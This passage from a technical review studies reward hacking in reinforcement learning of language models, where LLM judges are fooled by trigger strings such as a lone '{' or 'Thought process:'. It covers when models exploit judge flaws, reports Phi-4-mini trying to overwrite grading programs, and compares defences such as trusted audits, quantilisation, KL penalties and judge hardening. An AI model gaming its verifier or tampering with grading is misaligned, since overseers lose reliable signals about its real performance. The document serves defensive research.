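They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with a language model judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 patterns, including a lone "{" and "Thought process:", but the model almost never wrote any of them. So they first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of those answers with each pattern. They measured p on 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of what the model writes in a training run.

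The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest FPR in only six. Within the 300 steps of these runs, the model did not learn to exploit any flaw with an exposure below 1.92. It exploited flaws only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved 17% of the time. On such problems, a false reward is often the only reward in its group and so produces a large advantage.

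Exposure predicts only the first flaw the model exploits. In some runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often, although that pattern's exposure before training had been as low as 0.89. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern, and the model exploited another each time. Exposure had predicted the new pattern in three of these runs.

These results come from one small model that the researchers had taught to write the patterns. Without that preparation, it exploited nothing in 300 steps. The method also requires someone to list the possible flaws in advance.

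### Error rates that depend on features

The corrections for random noise use one FPR and one FNR for all outputs. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has tested either the corrections of Cai and colleagues or noise-corrected GRPO against an exploitable false positive. The newer runs by Lyu and colleagues use uncorrected verdicts, so they do not test this either. The argument against the corrections therefore still relies on algebra, in which dividing by J enlarges a trigger's advantage.

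A natural extension is to let the rates depend on features x of the output, such as its format or length:

r̂ = (r̃ − FPR(x)) / J(x)

If, among outputs with the same features, the verdict depends only on whether the output is correct, r̂ averages to the true reward for every output. Training can then change how often each kind of output appears without changing the error rates for that kind.

Cai and colleagues tested noise that depends on the answer's format. Suppose half of the correct answers are in a standard format with an FNR of 0.05, and half are in another format with an FNR of 0.45. The pooled FNR is then 0.25, and with an FPR of 0.2, J is 0.55. Correcting with the pooled rates gives correct answers an average reward of 1.36 in the standard format and 0.64 in the other. Correcting with separate rates for each format makes both averages 1. GRPO's standardisation does not cancel the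 separate-rate correction when a group contains both formats, because an accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.07 in the standard format and 2.29 in the other.

#### What such a model needs

Designers cannot use verdicts alone to identify error rates that depend on the agent's behaviour, just as they cannot identify separate rates for each state that way. They again need trusted labels, several independent verdicts on the same output, or an assumption that similar outputs have similar error rates.

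Trusted labels are expensive, and estimating an error rate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 of them. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of output, so estimating two error rates for each at that precision would take about 131,000 labels. A logistic regression with 11 coefficients per rate would need far fewer, but it assumes that each feature's effect on the log-odds of an error doesn't depend on the other features.

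The formula also cannot help with a trigger that always works, because J is 0 for outputs that contain it, as it is for the shower. The designer has to check those outputs some other way. If the trigger is not among the features, the model still averages over it and leaves the bias in place.

#### Evidence from learning from preferences

The closest tests in reinforcement learning come from preference-based methods. A teacher sees two clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward function to these choices. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the probability N that the teacher's choice flips depend on the pair of clips. Then

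P(teacher picks clip 1) = N + (1 − 2N) · P(clip 1 is better)

This is the usual linear relation with FPR = FNR = N and J = 1 − 2N, except that N varies from pair to pair. In one noise model, the teacher errs more often when the clips are similar. In another, it errs on every pair that the learned reward function scores nearly equally, so J is −1 for those pairs and 1 for the rest. Asking about the same pair again would only repeat the error.

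Li and colleagues tested RIME, a method that filters out unreliable preferences and was designed for uniform noise, on three simulated robots with 10% to 40% of the preferences flipped. RIME did much worse under some kinds of feature-dependent noise, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. On the Walker robot, however, errors tied to large motor forces harmed RIME less than uniform errors did. Li and colleagues also found that errors by language models acting as teachers resembled feature-dependent noise.

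The study is evidence that assuming uniform noise can do harm. It compares existing methods and does not fit a feature-dependent correction, so it is not evidence that modelling the features would fix the problem.

### Alternating with a trusted verifier

Training with occasional access to a correct verifier requires no noise model. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular training steps. In the runs that had plateaued, using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. The run that had collapsed still collapsed, but more slowly, when the perfect verifier was used sparsely. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

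In most cases the trigger remained, and the flawed verifier's FPR still rose to 1. The model learned both to write the trigger and to solve the problem. Once every answer contains the trigger, the flawed verifier gives them all the same reward, and the algorithm discards groups in which all rewards are equal. The model then learns only from the trusted steps, which explains the delay.

Collapse is probably harder to prevent because between trusted steps the model unlearns the arithmetic. If 0.6% of its answers are correct, as at the end of the collapsed run without trusted steps, only 2.4% of groups of four contain a correct answer for the trusted verifier to reward.

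A run of 500 steps produces 128,000 answers, so using trusted verdicts in one step in ten requires 12,800 of them, and using them in one step in two requires 64,000. A program can easily give that many verdicts, but human experts can't. Choosing the cases carefully may reduce the number needed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained on its own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random.

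Trusted verdicts can also correct rewards one output at a time. If an auditor checks each output with probability p, the corrected reward is

r̂ = r̃ + (r − r̃) / p for an audited output

r̂ = r̃ for any other

This averages to the true reward r, whatever the error depends on. With p = 0.1, a wrong output with a trigger receives 1 without an audit and −9 with one, which averages to 0. The variance is (r − r̃)² (1 − p) / p, which is 9 here and zero for outputs the verifier scores correctly. GRPO's standardisation would distort these averages, so the method needs a fixed scale. Egashira and colleagues did not test this variant. Everitt and colleagues propose a related remedy, in which the agent learns about one state while in another. For example, the house robot asks somebody in the kitchen about the shower.

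### Quantilisation

An agent without any trusted feedback can still limit how hard it optimises. Quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues take from Taylor (2016), means choosing at random among the options with high observed reward instead of taking the one with the highest. Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

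#### The regret bound

Let there be S states, at most q of them corrupt, and let m be the number with an observed reward of at least δ. In the worst case, q of these m states are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. The others have a true reward of at least δ, so the agent's average true reward is at least

δ (1 − q/m)

The bound also needs high rewards to be common. If at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ, then m is at least (1 − δ) S. The best policy earns at most 1 per step, so the regret per step is at most

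1 − δ (1 − q / ((1 − δ) S))

A low δ accepts mediocre states, while a high δ leaves few states to choose from, so that the corrupt ones make up a larger share. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives (1 − δ)² = q/S, so the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/S). Substituting it gives

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/S))²

With 10 corrupt states among 1,000, δ is 0.9 and the bound is 0.19.

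The proof assumes that high true rewards are common, but m counts high observed rewards. A corrupt state with a high true reward could have a low observed reward, so m would not count it. The bound still holds, because that state is one of the q errors but does not add a bad state to those the agent chooses from.

The method works well only when good states far outnumber corrupt ones. With two corrupt states among 1,000, its regret bound is 0.09, whereas agents that settle in the state they consider best have a worst-case regret of 0.999. In the house with five risky rooms, two of them corrupt, the bound is 0.86, which is higher than the 0.8 for those agents.

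It also assumes that the agent can reach every state, can stay in any state and knows roughly what share of states is corrupt. For tasks where the agent has to keep moving, Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states. They say it is unsuitable for practical use, and its bound is often weak.

Choosing at random would not help if corruption also affected states at random, instead of the ones an optimiser prefers. It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or over states. Suppose that one action leads to a good state with a reward of nearly 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that sometimes picks a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. The quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it picks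 the good one half of the time.

#### Gridworld results

Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There are one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles have a reward of 0.1. These are the average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
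|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all of its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher values, did little better.

At all three thresholds, the quantilising agent should choose each goal tile and the corrupt tile with equal probability, which gives an expected reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With one goal tile, the agent did far worse at the two higher thresholds than its definition implies, so the experimental agent may have worked differently from the theoretical one.

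Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45. An agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there permanently. Most tiles in this grid have a low reward, but the theorem assumes that high rewards are common, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

### What a KL penalty limits

In language model training, a KL penalty works similarly to quantilisation. The optimal policy weights each output by its starting probability times exp(r̃/β). If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output, exp(r̃/β) is the same for all accepted outputs. With a small β, the trained model therefore chooses among the accepted outputs in proportion to how likely it was to write them before training.

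The KL penalty thus keeps a rare trigger rare on questions the starting model often answers correctly, but not on hard ones. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts and writes the trigger once in 100, ten out of eleven accepted outputs contain the trigger. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation occurs on hard problems, although their runs had no KL penalty. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, a weak penalty lets the trigger dominate on easy questions too, as in the earlier example.

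The experimental results are mixed. The run that ended in "Thought Process:" collapsed despite a KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on GSM8K with a small Qwen judge learned to fool it with extra brackets and HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty and gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients, each prevented most of this, but gradient regularisation gave better final accuracy. Training with a weaker judge and gradient regularisation also matched the result of training with a stronger judge and no regularisation. The researchers caution that for some flawed rewards, gradient regularisation could itself cause hacking.

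A stronger penalty also holds back honest learning, so choosing β means weighing the two effects without seeing the true reward.

### Hardening the judge

Designers can also train the judge to reject the outputs that fool it. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their judge on the phrases they had found and then repeated their 20 runs. Eight of the original runs had collapsed, but none did with the fine-tuned judge. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42.

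A fresh search still found phrases that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the lowest exposure at which any flaw took hold was 1.92. To reach that level by their measure, a phrase with an FPR of 31% would have to appear in about 2.4% of the answers, and one with an FPR of 8.75% in 8.6%. Hardening therefore makes exploitation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The threshold comes from runs of only 300 steps, and in other runs the model switched from the flaw it had exploited first to patterns with a lower exposure.

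Zhao and colleagues made a judge harder to fool by training it on truncated answers labelled as incorrect. The judge then accepted their known trigger phrases only 0.1% of the time, but they did not train a model using its judgements as the reward.

Designers can't rely on accuracy when choosing a judge. Lyu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned judge, which was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, with the original model, which was 93.3% accurate. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the model being trained exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Another judge, xVerify, accepted none of the 14 patterns tested on more than 0.4% of problems, and the model being trained never exploited it.

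Some flaws are easier to fix in the task than in the judge. Zhang found that auditing 16 programs per task predicts which tasks have unit tests that will reward wrong code, and that fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the false positives. Gupta and Joshi found that only rechecking the labels worked when answer keys were wrong.

They count seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. In one, Wu and Tang used the model's internal activations to identify attempts to overwrite the grading program, and reduced the advantage assigned to those attempts. Phi-4-mini's rate of successful cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.
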